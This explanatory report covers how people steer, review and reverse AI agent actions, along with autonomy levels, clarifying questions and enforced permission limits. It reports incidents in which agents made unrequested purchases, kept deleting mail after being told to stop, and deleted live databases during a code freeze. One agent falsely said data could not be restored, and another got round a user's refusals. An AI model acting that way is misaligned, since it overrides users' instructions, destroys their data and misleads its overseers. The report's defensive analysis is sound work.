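# Controlling AI actions before and after they happen: steering, review and undo

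## The points at which a person can control an AI action

An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps with tools, such as files, a web browser or a user's accounts, to reach a goal the user has set. A chatbot can suggest which emails to delete or which flight to book, but an agent with access to the user's mailbox and payment card can delete the emails and book the flight itself. Users can control an agent's work before it acts by saying what they want, setting limits and approving plans. While it works, they can sometimes pause or redirect it. Afterwards, they can check the result and change or reverse it.

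Researchers define "agent" differently. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a matter of degree, based on how much work a system does between moments of human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates agency from autonomy, which people often confuse. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the system's tools, and autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed the system to run without its user. A program that runs all day in the background but can only use a calculator has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Developers can therefore restrain an agent by removing tools, or by leaving them in place and requiring the agent to consult its user.

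### One task, from instruction to consequence

Suppose a user gives an assistant access to a mailbox, a browser and a saved payment card, and asks it to clear old newsletters from the inbox and book a trip to Lisbon for a conference in May. The table shows what the user can do at each of the seven stages of that request.

| Stage | In the example | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user asks for a cleared inbox and a booked trip | Steer: give dates, a budget, senders to keep |
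| Interpretation | The agent takes "old" to mean older than six months, and "trip" to mean a flight and a hotel | Steer: correct the reading, if the agent shows it |
| Plan | Find the newsletters, delete them, compare flights, pay, reserve a room | Edit the plan, approve it or reject it |
| Pending action | The agent has selected 1,140 messages; a €310 fare is in the basket | Review the selection, approve or refuse the action, pause |
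| Commit point | The mail service deletes the messages; the airline charges the card | Stop only what has not yet run |
| Result | A shorter inbox, a ticket, a hotel reservation | Review, revise, undo where possible |
| Later consequences | A receipt turns out to be missing in August; a colleague has planned a meeting around the flight | Repair what is still repairable |

Interpretation is the stage a user is most likely to miss, because an agent can interpret a request without showing anything on the screen. Many shops send receipts and advertisements from the same address, so a rule meant to catch newsletters may also catch receipts. The user never said what should happen to receipts and had no reason to think of it.

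Both halves of the example resemble real incidents among the 695 publicly reported ones that Wang and colleagues analysed. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked through a web browser, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. He wanted only information, but the agent bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card before he could refuse. In another, an agent built on the OpenClaw software began deleting a woman's Gmail inbox in bulk and kept going when she told it to stop. She permanently lost more than 200 emails.

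The last row of the table can involve people who never dealt with the agent. One agent in the same collection removed another member from a waiting list while exploring what it could do in a booking system. When its user asked it to reverse the change, it reported that it could not restore the member's place.

### What "before" and "after" mean

The commit point is the moment an action takes effect outside a draft or test area. "Before" and "after" are relative to that moment, not to when the model finishes its output. Suppose the assistant writes to the Lisbon hotel to ask for a late check-in. While the finished message is in the drafts folder, it has had no effect, and a user who reads it and finds a mistake can fix it with a few keystrokes. Once the message has been sent, the user can only send a second one to correct it.

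Input steering is everything a user does before an action to shape it, from the first instruction to the last approval. Output review is inspecting what the system has produced or done in order to accept, correct or reject it. Review can happen before or after the commit point, and when it happens before, it can also be steering. For example, the list of 1,140 selected messages is an output of the agent's search and also the basis for deciding what it does next, so a user who removes three receipts from the list is both reviewing and steering.

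A long task also has many commit points. Deleting the newsletters may involve a thousand small ones. Booking the flight and booking the hotel have one each, so a user who steps in between them has a ticket but no room. Where the commit points fall depends on the product as well as the task. If the mail service moves deleted messages to a bin, the commit point comes later, when a person or an automatic process empties the bin, and the user can recover the messages until then.

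Wang and colleagues describe a user's power over an agent as one capacity exercised at three points: limiting what the agent will do, stopping it while it works, and reversing what it has done. In the incidents they read, users could usually hand over a task or shut down a whole feature, but had few options in between. The collection includes only publicly reported failures, so it cannot show how often agents in ordinary use lack those intermediate controls.

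### Older ideas about control

In the mid-1980s, the human-computer interaction researchers Hutchins, Hollan and Norman described both sides of this problem in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, as two gulfs between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution lies between what the person intends and the actions the system makes available. The gulf of evaluation lies between the state of the system and the person's understanding of it, including whether the goal has been met. In Norman's account, a user repeats a loop of forming a goal and an intention, working out which actions will serve it, carrying them out, perceiving and interpreting the new state, and comparing it with the goal.

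An agent lets the user state a goal in ordinary language without knowing which menus to open, so the gulf of execution looks narrower. But the user now has to make the goal clear to a system that will choose the steps, and an instruction such as "clear the old newsletters" leaves most of the choices open. The gulf of evaluation tends to widen. A user who delegates the job doesn't see each message as they would when deleting by hand, so they have to work out from a shorter inbox what used to be in it.

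Direct manipulation, the subject of that paper, was one answer to the two gulfs. The user acts on visible objects, for example by dragging a file into a folder, and sees the effect at once. Software agents were another answer, and in 1997 Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab publicly debated the two approaches. Shneiderman favoured interfaces that people could understand, predict and control, partly because they kept responsibility with the user. Maes replied that people had more to keep track of than they could handle by hand, and that software that knew their habits should take over some of it. She expected people to use agents alongside direct manipulation.

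Later work looked for rules about when each should apply. According to *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), Eric Horvitz had proposed twenty years earlier that a system should weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting on an uncertain guess against those of waiting for the user. Norman and Kristina Höök had each recommended safeguards such as verification steps or adjustable levels of autonomy. Amershi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, gathered 168 candidate recommendations from industry, the press and research papers and reduced them to 18 guidelines. Forty-nine design practitioners then tested the guidelines against 20 popular products.

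The 18 guidelines are grouped by when they apply. Two apply at the start, when the user needs to learn what the system can do and how often it may err. Four apply during interaction, five when the system is wrong, and seven over time. Several describe controls that an agent also needs. Users should be able to edit, refine or recover easily when the system errs, and to set overall limits on what it monitors and how it behaves. When the user's goal is unclear, the system should ask or do less.

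None of the 18 guidelines tells a designer to get permission before an action takes effect. The products behind the guidelines recommended songs, completed sentences and suggested routes, and the user decided what to do with each suggestion. An early draft included telling the user when to take control and falling back to a human where appropriate, but the team found few applications of either in the products it inspected and merged both into the guideline about unclear goals. Wang and colleagues, who built their own analysis on the 2019 stages, note that guidance of that generation assumed the user was present at every output, because users still took any resulting action themselves.

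Much of the older usability advice still applies. Cohoon (2026), a user experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, applies usability rules from 1990 to the planning, execution and evaluation of AI actions. A stop button, or version control for code, provides the "clearly marked exits" that the older advice calls for. That advice also says to help people foresee the consequences of a choice, which a coding tool can do by showing programmers the proposed changes before they accept them.

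### Five levels of autonomy

A user has more or fewer of these controls depending on how the developer set up the agent. Feng and colleagues sort these setups into five levels, each named after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with a research request, but the Lisbon trip shows the differences just as well.

- Level 1, the user as operator. The user plans and runs the whole job. The agent helps when called, perhaps by summarising hotel reviews, and may suggest a search but does not run it until the user agrees.
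- Level 2, the user as collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. The two divide the work, so the user might choose the flight while the agent sorts the newsletters. The user can change the agent's work and take it over at any time.
- Level 3, the user as consultant. The agent leads, and asks for preferences and advice along the way. The user may have no means of taking over or of editing the work directly, but can comment on the plan, pause the agent and request changes to earlier steps.
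- Level 4, the user as approver. The user says in advance which actions need approval, such as any payment. The agent shows its plan for information only, and comes back when it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches an action that requires a signature.
- Level 5, the user as observer. The user can read a log of what the agent does and can shut everything down with an emergency switch. No other control remains.

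As the level rises, the user first loses direct editing and takeover, then a say in the plan, then approval of single actions, until only the off switch is left. Someone watching a level 5 agent pick the wrong week in May could stop the entire job but could not correct the date. Feng and colleagues doubt that such agents are worth their risks in most cases. They make exceptions for work so complex that a user's intervention would make it worse, and for closed test environments where the agent's actions have no outside effects.

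The paper argues that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every step, and a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. The argument is conceptual, and the levels are sketches of possible designs that no user study supports. They cover only the user's role while the agent is running. At both level 2 and level 4, whether the user can recover a deleted message or get a fare refunded afterwards depends on the mail service or the airline.

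The incident analysis by Wang and colleagues suggests that a low level of autonomy is not a safeguard in itself. They coded 453 of their 695 incidents as low autonomy, meaning that the user was involved in each contribution the system made, and 242 as high autonomy. All 12 kinds of failure they identified occurred in both groups. Low-autonomy incidents most often required repairing a statement, such as a false claim about a person, whereas high-autonomy incidents most often required repairing something the agent had already done.

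### Longer tasks, fewer looks

Agents are becoming able to finish longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the AI evaluator METR, found that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. METR expresses the length of task a model can manage as a time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains that this is the time a human needs for software tasks that an AI system solves with 50% probability. It does not measure how long the agent runs.

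A person working through a long task makes many small decisions, and each is a chance to notice a mistake or ask a colleague. An agent can make all of these decisions between receiving the instruction and returning the result. Unless the developer builds in stops, a longer task therefore means more commit points between the user's checks. When a task is as long as the agent's time horizon, the finished work the user returns to is as likely to be a failure as a success.

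Clock time is a poor measure of that interval because agents can act much faster than people can follow. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent working on a routine task in the programming tool Cursor took about nine seconds to delete a company's live database and every backup stored with it.

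## Telling the system what is wanted before it acts

Stating an intent means telling the system what result the user wants, such as "clear the old newsletters". Setting a limit rules something out whatever the result, as in "never delete anything from my bank". Approving a plan means accepting a proposal the system has already made, for example by clicking "go ahead" under a list of steps. One sentence can both state an intent and set a limit, as "find a flight under €350" does. A user approving a plan only has to recognise a good one, but a user stating an intent has to come up with it themselves, often before seeing anything the system might do.

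### Prompts and standing instructions

To write a good free-text prompt, the user needs to know what they want, which details the system can't infer, and how to put those details into words.

People tend to give AI tools short instructions. Lehmann and Buschek (2024), in *Functional Flexibility in Generative AI Interfaces*, studied text editing with AI over four years, starting in 2020. They asked 121 people to write out how they would ask an AI to do tasks such as revising or summarising a passage, and used the answers to design a text editor with a chat assistant. The ten people who tried the editor fell back on short commands and did not use the chat to negotiate over the text they got back.

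How much a short prompt harms the result depends on what it leaves out. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 computer tasks so that the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They carried out 20,160 runs with five models and four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it reads). Agents completed the task in 77% of runs with full instructions, but in only 14% when the goal was missing. When the constraints were missing, they completed it in 78%, but every one of those completed runs broke a rule from the full instructions. The agents had never received those rules, so this result measures the effect of leaving them out, not whether agents follow rules. A forgotten constraint is therefore probably harder for a user to notice than a forgotten goal, because the work may look fine instead of coming back unfinished.

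How well an agent does also depends on who is asking. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 74 web tasks, worded either as in the original benchmarks or by AI-simulated users of different ages, educations and jobs. Averaged over nine models, agents met 69% of the requirements with the original wording and 44% with the simulated users' wording. Omissions alone explained 17% of the cases in which simulated users got a worse result, with 23% for older users and 6% for experts. In 60% of cases, the agent acted on what the user had asked for but still got something wrong, so a fuller prompt might not have helped. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with 451 people in which simulated users made more complete opening requests, so real users may leave out more.

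A standing instruction file saves the user from repeating themselves. Programmers put a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in a project, and a coding agent reads it at the start of each task. To write a good one, the user has to predict which facts and preferences will hold for future tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of coding agent and model on 438 tasks. The agents followed the files' instructions, but the files did not significantly raise the share of tasks solved, and they raised costs by more than 20% on average. Files written by developers did better than files generated by AI, though their gain of 2.4% over having no file could be due to chance. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) evaluated 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex and also found no measurable effect on correctness. The agents failed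 mostly because they had trouble writing the code, not because they lacked facts about the project. Both studies judged solutions by running tests, which don't measure whether the code follows a team's own conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues think the files are useful for specifying those conventions.

### Menus, toolbars and generated controls

Sliders, menus and buttons let users choose part of a request instead of putting it into words, but users have to understand the labels and guess what each setting will do. In the inbox example, a slider for the age of messages would have shown the user that "old" needs a number. There would have been a control for receipts only if a designer had thought to include one.

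For their second prototype, Lehmann and Buschek replaced the chat assistant with a toolbar of ready-made functions and a box for free prompts. The twelve participants switched between buttons and prompts as the task required, and used several functions in a row to reach a goal. Lehmann and Buschek use the term "functional flexibility" for how much of what a model can do is available through an interface. Free prompts give the most flexibility, but users have to work out what is worth asking for. Because the two studies had so few participants, and a different group for each prototype, they can't show which interface works better.

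Another approach is to have the AI create controls for each request. *Dynamic Prompt Middleware* (Drosos, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat system that does this. When a user asks for an explanation of a spreadsheet formula, for example, a language model reads the prompt and writes a set of options, such as level of detail, areas to focus on and learning objective. These appear as buttons, checkboxes or text boxes with preset values. The system answers immediately and rewrites the answer whenever the user changes an option. Users can also ask for missing controls. Microsoft's *Promptions*, a version for developers to build on, works the same way. Users need to know less in advance than with a free prompt, because the options remind them what they could specify.

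Drosos and colleagues compared this system with one that offered the same fixed controls for every prompt. Sixteen people who already used generative AI tried both systems, half starting with each. With each system, they had up to seven minutes for each of three tasks: getting an explanation of a formula or some code, summarizing a text, and learning a data analysis skill. The team balanced the task sets across the two systems. Participants rated the controls, their confidence and their mental load on seven-point scales, then compared the systems directly and gave interviews. The team did not test how well participants understood the material.

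Participants preferred the generated controls to the fixed ones, with a mean rating of 2.8 on a scale from 1 (favouring generated) to 7 (favouring fixed). They rated the generated controls as more effective (6.4 against 5.8) and felt less need for further control (2.8 against 4.4). Mental load and confidence did not differ significantly, and the fixed controls did better on a task that involved explaining Python code. The statistics are weaker than they look because the team used a test meant for separate groups, although the same people rated both systems, and applied it to many questions.

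In the interviews, one of the most common difficulties was predicting how a control would change the answer. One participant changed the expertise setting and was surprised to get a different number of examples. Another saw no difference between "beginner" and "intermediate" until they also asked for a longer response. Yet participants rated their understanding of the controls fairly highly in both systems. Drosos and colleagues suggest this is because several people had learned what the options did by clicking through them quickly and watching the answer change. That works for explanations, which take seconds to rewrite and affect nothing else. Users couldn't learn what a "central" setting does in a hotel-booking agent this way, because each trial would be a real booking.

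### Examples, and a rule for when to ask

Examples let a user show what they want without putting it into words. Someone who can't define "newsletter" can still mark ten messages as newsletters and ten as not. They need to recognise clear cases and include borderline ones. If none of the twenty messages is a receipt from a shop that also sends advertisements, the agent doesn't learn how to classify such receipts.

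*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant that learned from examples. It read emails in Microsoft Outlook and offered to open the calendar or schedule a meeting. Its developers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from what the user did. For each new message, it estimated the probability that the user wanted its help, then chose whether to act, ask or do nothing.

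The choice followed from expected utility. Call the probability that the user wants the action *p*. The designer or the user gives each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1. The expected value of acting is then:

*p* × (value of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting when the user doesn't)

The same sum gives the expected value of asking and of doing nothing, and the system picks the option with the highest value of the three. In the inbox example, suppose that one message may or may not be a newsletter and that deletion is permanent. The values here are made up.

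| What the agent does | If the user wants the message gone | If the user wants to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | 1.0 | 0 |
| Leaves it alone | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Asks | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If *p* is the agent's probability that the user wants the message gone, deleting it is worth *p* and leaving it alone is worth 1 − 0.4*p*. Asking is worth 0.9 whatever the user wants, because the user gets the right result after a small interruption. At *p* = 0.80, deleting scores 0.80, leaving it scores 0.68 and asking scores 0.90, so the agent should ask. It should leave the message alone when *p* is below 0.25, delete it without asking when *p* is above 0.90, and ask in between.

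Changing the values moves these thresholds. Suppose deleted messages go to a bin, where the user can recover them, so a wrong deletion is worth 0.8. The agent should now delete whenever *p* is above 0.50, and at 80% it no longer needs to ask. If deletion is permanent but the user is busy, so that a question is worth only 0.7, asking is never the best choice. The agent then deletes whenever *p* is above about 0.71, so at 80% it accepts a one-in-five chance of destroying something the user wanted. A designer who overestimates how much a question annoys the user can therefore make an agent take too much risk. Horvitz let LookOut's users change the values or set the two thresholds themselves.

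With 1,140 messages, the agent would have to ask about groups, such as all mail from shops that also send receipts, because hundreds of separate questions would be more trouble than they were worth. The rule also works only if *p* is realistic. An agent that has never considered that some messages might be receipts will be nearly certain they are all newsletters, and won't ask.

### How often agents ask, and what it achieves

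When the system asks a clarifying question, the user only has to know the answer, not anticipate what the system is missing. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that agents differ greatly in how often they ask. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks that agents could do with complete instructions, then let the agents question a simulated user who had the missing details. The table shows some of the results for models current at the start of 2026. Success means that at least one of three attempts worked.

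| Tasks | Model | Runs in which it asked | Success without asking | Success when able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Using software tools | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Using software tools | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| Repairing code | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Repairing code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Repairing code | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

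Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of the tool tasks when the instructions were complete. Its success rate fell by 53 percentage points when they were incomplete, and asking questions recovered 31 of those points.

The newer models in Huang and colleagues' experiments asked questions less often. With three of the four harnesses, they asked in about 9% to 11% of runs with incomplete instructions, and with the fourth, NullClaw, in 27%. Asking varied more between harnesses than between models, so developers can influence it without training a new model. Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking without answering the agents' questions. They replaced each run that contained a question with the same agent's results under full instructions. When the goal was missing, estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the constraints were missing, it rose only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents seldom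 asked about rules nobody had mentioned.

Requiring agents to ask more questions does not necessarily help. When Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before it acted, the share of simulated users' requirements it met fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. In their main experiment, 24% of the 609 questions agents asked were about something the user had left out. These results are consistent with those of Pu and colleagues, who removed information the agents needed and gave it to the simulated user. Most of the failures that Li and colleagues recorded had causes other than missing information, and asking a question can't fix a mistake in carrying out a clear request.

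A good question is about something that matters and that the user can answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, found that a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% when they removed information from bug reports. People who report bugs can usually describe what they saw, such as an error message, but not the internal state of a program. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore trained a small model to favour questions that were both useful and answerable. Its questions helped the coding agent as much as GPT-5's did, and it asked an average of 3.0 per task instead of 5.1. An agent also has to decide whether to ask at all. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to make this decision. The agent asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, and its decision was correct for 84% of all instructions, vague or clear. Other methods that asked about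 as often were noticeably less accurate.

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated users, who never get tired or annoyed. Pu and colleagues tried to account for the burden of interruptions by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 how busy its user was. Over 300 runs, it asked 266 questions when told the user was waiting to help and 124 when told the user was a busy executive. The gain in partial progress on the tasks fell from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points, although the gain per question was larger.

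In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask questions that users could answer easily, without reading documentation or inspecting code. Then 33 people with programming experience worked on coding tasks with this model, the same model before training, or GPT-5. The trained model asked questions in 98% of sessions, against 35% for the other two. Participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of its sessions, and more often complained that the others asked too few. The trained model solved 71% of the tasks, compared with 70% before training, but its overall rating rose from 3.45 to 3.75. GPT-5 solved 85% and scored 3.79. People evidently valued the questions for more than their effect on success. Some still found the trained model's questions excessive or generic, and it asked more hard questions as well as more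 easy ones.

An agent can make it easier for users to say what they want by suggesting answers. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, the agent paused to confirm how the user wanted to work and offered a set of options. A question with options is similar to a generated control.

### When users don't yet know what they want

The main objection to steering a system by stated intent is that people often learn what they want only when they see a result. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who requests a personal essay in a "unique tone" but can't say which tone when asked. They reject one draft as too emotional and the next as too distant, and only then realise they want something restrained but still revealing. *User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems* (2025) similarly reports that some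 people looking for music could not put their preferences into words, and worked them out by exploring what the system recommended.

A longer prompt or a better question does little for such users, because they haven't yet worked out what they want. If the only result they can see is a completed booking, they will find out too late. But the system can often show them something concrete to react to before the commit point, such as a draft, a list of the messages an agent would delete, or three possible itineraries.

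Kim and colleagues trained two small language models to help users discover what they want. While a request is vague, the models offer options or partial drafts, and as the user's preferences become clearer, they refine a single version. In a study of 75 people doing writing tasks, those who used the trained models were more satisfied and finished sooner than those who used other models. Simulations gave similar results. The team also tried instructing untrained models to help users discover what they wanted. Llama mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and it did worse than without the instruction, while Qwen offered concrete options and did better. However, the team had programmed the simulated users to be unable to name a preference until the assistant brought it up, so the simulation results partly reflect that assumption. The human study is stronger evidence,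 but it covers only writing, where producing a draft takes almost no effort.

The options an assistant shows also influence what the user chooses. A traveller who sees three hotels near the conference centre may never consider staying by the river. Kim and colleagues assume that users already lean towards some preference and only need to discover it. They acknowledge that the assistant has more influence over what users come to want when users start with no leaning.

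A sample can also leave out the messages that matter to the user. Suppose the agent shows the user 20 of the 1,140 messages it has selected for deletion, and 30 of the full set are receipts. A random sample of 20 will contain no receipts about 58% of the time, and the user will approve a rule that deletes all 30. The agent could instead show the messages it is least sure about, which works better if it has noticed that receipts might be a problem. People discover other preferences only through experience. Someone can use photographs and a map to choose between two Lisbon hotels, but won't learn until the first night that they can't sleep above a tram line.

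## Limits the system is asked to respect and limits it cannot cross

A user who can't yet say which hotel they want may still know what the agent must not do, such as delete mail from the bank or spend more than €700. If they write that prohibition in the prompt, it influences the model's output along with the task, the emails the model reads and the results of its earlier steps, so the model may still produce the forbidden action. An enforced limit is part of the software around the model, which applies it whatever the model outputs.

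A language model can't delete an email by itself. It produces a request, such as "delete message 412", and a separate program passes the request to the mail service. That program, the operating system or the mail service can check the request and refuse it. If a forbidden request would still delete the message, the limit is only an instruction that the model is asked to follow.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Some rely on the agent's best efforts to comply. Others check each action with ordinary code, ask the user, or use a second AI model as a judge. The second model is a borderline case because the agent can't overrule it, but the model can make mistakes and may be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the AI reads.

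Written prohibitions are still useful. The coding agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested followed their instruction files, and users can write down wishes that no program can check, such as "keep anything sentimental". But users can't rely on written prohibitions when a single failure would be serious. The woman who lost her emails to an OpenClaw agent had told it to "confirm before acting", as Yan notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

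### How enforced limits work

The Lisbon trip and the inbox can illustrate the main kinds of enforced limit.

- A deny list names forbidden actions, and the software compares each request with the list. It might block the command that deletes files but miss a short program, written by the agent, that does the same thing.
- Read-only access lets the agent look at data without changing it. The agent could list the old newsletters but not delete them. It could still reveal their contents if it had some way to send messages.
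- A narrowly scoped credential is a digital key that works only for certain actions or data. The mail service could issue one that allows moving messages to the bin but not emptying it.
- A spending cap makes the bank or payment service decline charges above a set amount. A cap of €350 per payment would allow ten payments of €300, so the user also needs a cap on the total. Neither would prevent a €310 booking for the wrong week.
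- Separate test and production environments give the agent a copy to work on, while customers use the live system. The separation fails if the test copy contains a key to the live one.
- An expiry date ends a permission automatically. The service rejects the agent's key after, say, an hour, but the agent can do a lot of damage in that hour.

All of these also work only if the agent cannot change them. An agent that can edit its own deny list, or that finds a more powerful key in another file, can get past the limit.

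### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. A "code and action freeze" was supposed to prevent changes to live systems, but the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze. The freeze was therefore only a request. The agent could delete live data because the app used one database for both development and production, which Lemkin's team had not realised. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence of the cause because it is more text from the same model, which had also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data.

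Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced a mode for planning without changing code, and a separation of the development and production databases that he said would prevent such deletions "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but not the production one. It can usually read live data through a read-only copy.

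With that separation in place, the agent could not have deleted the live database directly, regardless of how it responded to the eleven warnings. But it could still have changed the code during the freeze or deleted the development data. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze either.

Some of the agent's work can still reach the live database. When a user publishes the app, Replit updates the live database with any changes the agent has made to the structure of the development database, such as removing a column. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename, the data in that column is lost. An app can also use an outside database, and what the agent can do to the data there depends on the credentials the user supplied.

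### Kiro and the second signature

In December 2025, a service run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Financial Times first reported the outage, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer operating it, with the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

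Wang and colleagues write that Kiro "bypassed" the two-person sign-off, which suggests that it got around a working check. But The Decoder reports that nothing required a second person to sign off on these changes.

Amazon blames user error, specifically a role configured with the wrong permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

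The two sides disagree about whether to blame AI, but both describe an engineer whose access was too broad and an agent that used it. If Kiro had had its own credential, without permission to delete production systems, it could not have deleted this one, even with the engineer's role misconfigured. A two-person rule built into the deployment system would have held the change until a colleague reviewed it, though the colleague might have approved it. Giving Kiro exactly its operator's permissions could not help, because the operator was allowed to delete the environment. Amazon's access controls were enforced limits, but the software applied them as configured, including the mistake.

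### Are limits set in advance the strongest control?

There is a good argument for limits the system cannot cross. Review works only if the user is paying attention, and undo works only if the action is reversible. An enforced limit works while the user is asleep, and even when someone has deceived the model. But the argument holds only if the user can foresee the danger and express the limit in terms the software can check, and if the limit doesn't block the task.

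Users often fail to foresee the danger. Lemkin's team knew it didn't want changes to live data, but didn't know that the agent's test database was the live one. One response is to give the agent only the permissions it needs, instead of trying to list everything that could go wrong. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege. To clear out newsletters, an agent needs to read mail and move messages to the bin. A credential that allows only those actions prevents it from forwarding the whole inbox to a stranger, even if the user never thought of that. The agent could still bin receipts, because the credential lets it move any message to the bin.

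Expressing the limit is harder, because software can check whether a request deletes a message but not whether the user will need the message later. Yan built a program in which a language model reads the names and descriptions of an agent's tools, sorts them by consequence, such as spending or deleting, and applies the user's rules. With simulated rules that banned each kind of action, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate for a typical set of tools may be lower.

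A rule against deleting production systems only works if the software can correctly identify them. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website and its database while working with the coding agent Claude Code. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation did not correctly distinguish real systems from those that were safe to delete. Grigorev eventually recovered the data with help from AWS.

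Even when the software applies a limit correctly, the limit may not match what the user meant. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Agent Do It?* that forbidding an agent to read a password file is different from forbidding anything that requires the password. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on in some other way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals.

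A user can avoid some of these problems by setting a cruder limit that software can check easily. For example, restricting the agent to a single project folder would have protected the other projects. But crude limits are more likely to block actions the task needs. An agent that can't spend money can't book the flight, and in Yan's user study, rules that banned a whole category of action blocked 11 actions that the task required.

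The usual answer is to widen the limit temporarily. For example, the agent could have no access to the user's card until the user has picked a flight. The user then authorises one payment of up to €320 to that airline within the next fifteen minutes, and the bank declines everything else. The user has to grant this permission somewhere the agent can't, because otherwise the agent could lift its own limits. Asking the user for permission brings back some of the reliance on attention that limits were supposed to remove, since a hurried user may authorise the wrong flight.

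The wider permission also has to end once it has served its purpose. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June 2026, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the history and still had it when reopened. The only permanent fixes they found were changing operating system settings, where available, or uninstalling the app. Only six of the 21 systems proposed in research clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

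The argument for limits the system cannot cross is strongest for severe actions that the task never requires, such as deleting a customer database while redesigning a web page. When the software cannot distinguish a harmful action from a useful one, such as deleting a receipt from deleting a newsletter, the argument is weakest.

### Which limits ordinary users can set

Products differ widely in the limits they offer. The table draws on Michael and Roesner's tests of five products, Yan's summary of Claude Code's documentation from August 2026, and Replit's current documentation.

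| Product | What the user can set | What the user can't do, or has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", an AI reviewer sometimes approves actions without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Access to particular folders | Withdraw access from an old session within the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval or refusal of each action that needs permission | Grant approval in advance |
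| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings found for its remote browser | Approve or refuse individual actions there |
| Codex | Whether an AI reviewer handles approvals | Turn the reviewer on for some tools only |
| Claude Code | Allow, ask and deny rules for tools, commands, file paths and web domains | Policies that an organisation manages centrally |
| Replit | Approval of structural changes to the live database | The agent's lack of write access to that database is Replit's rule |

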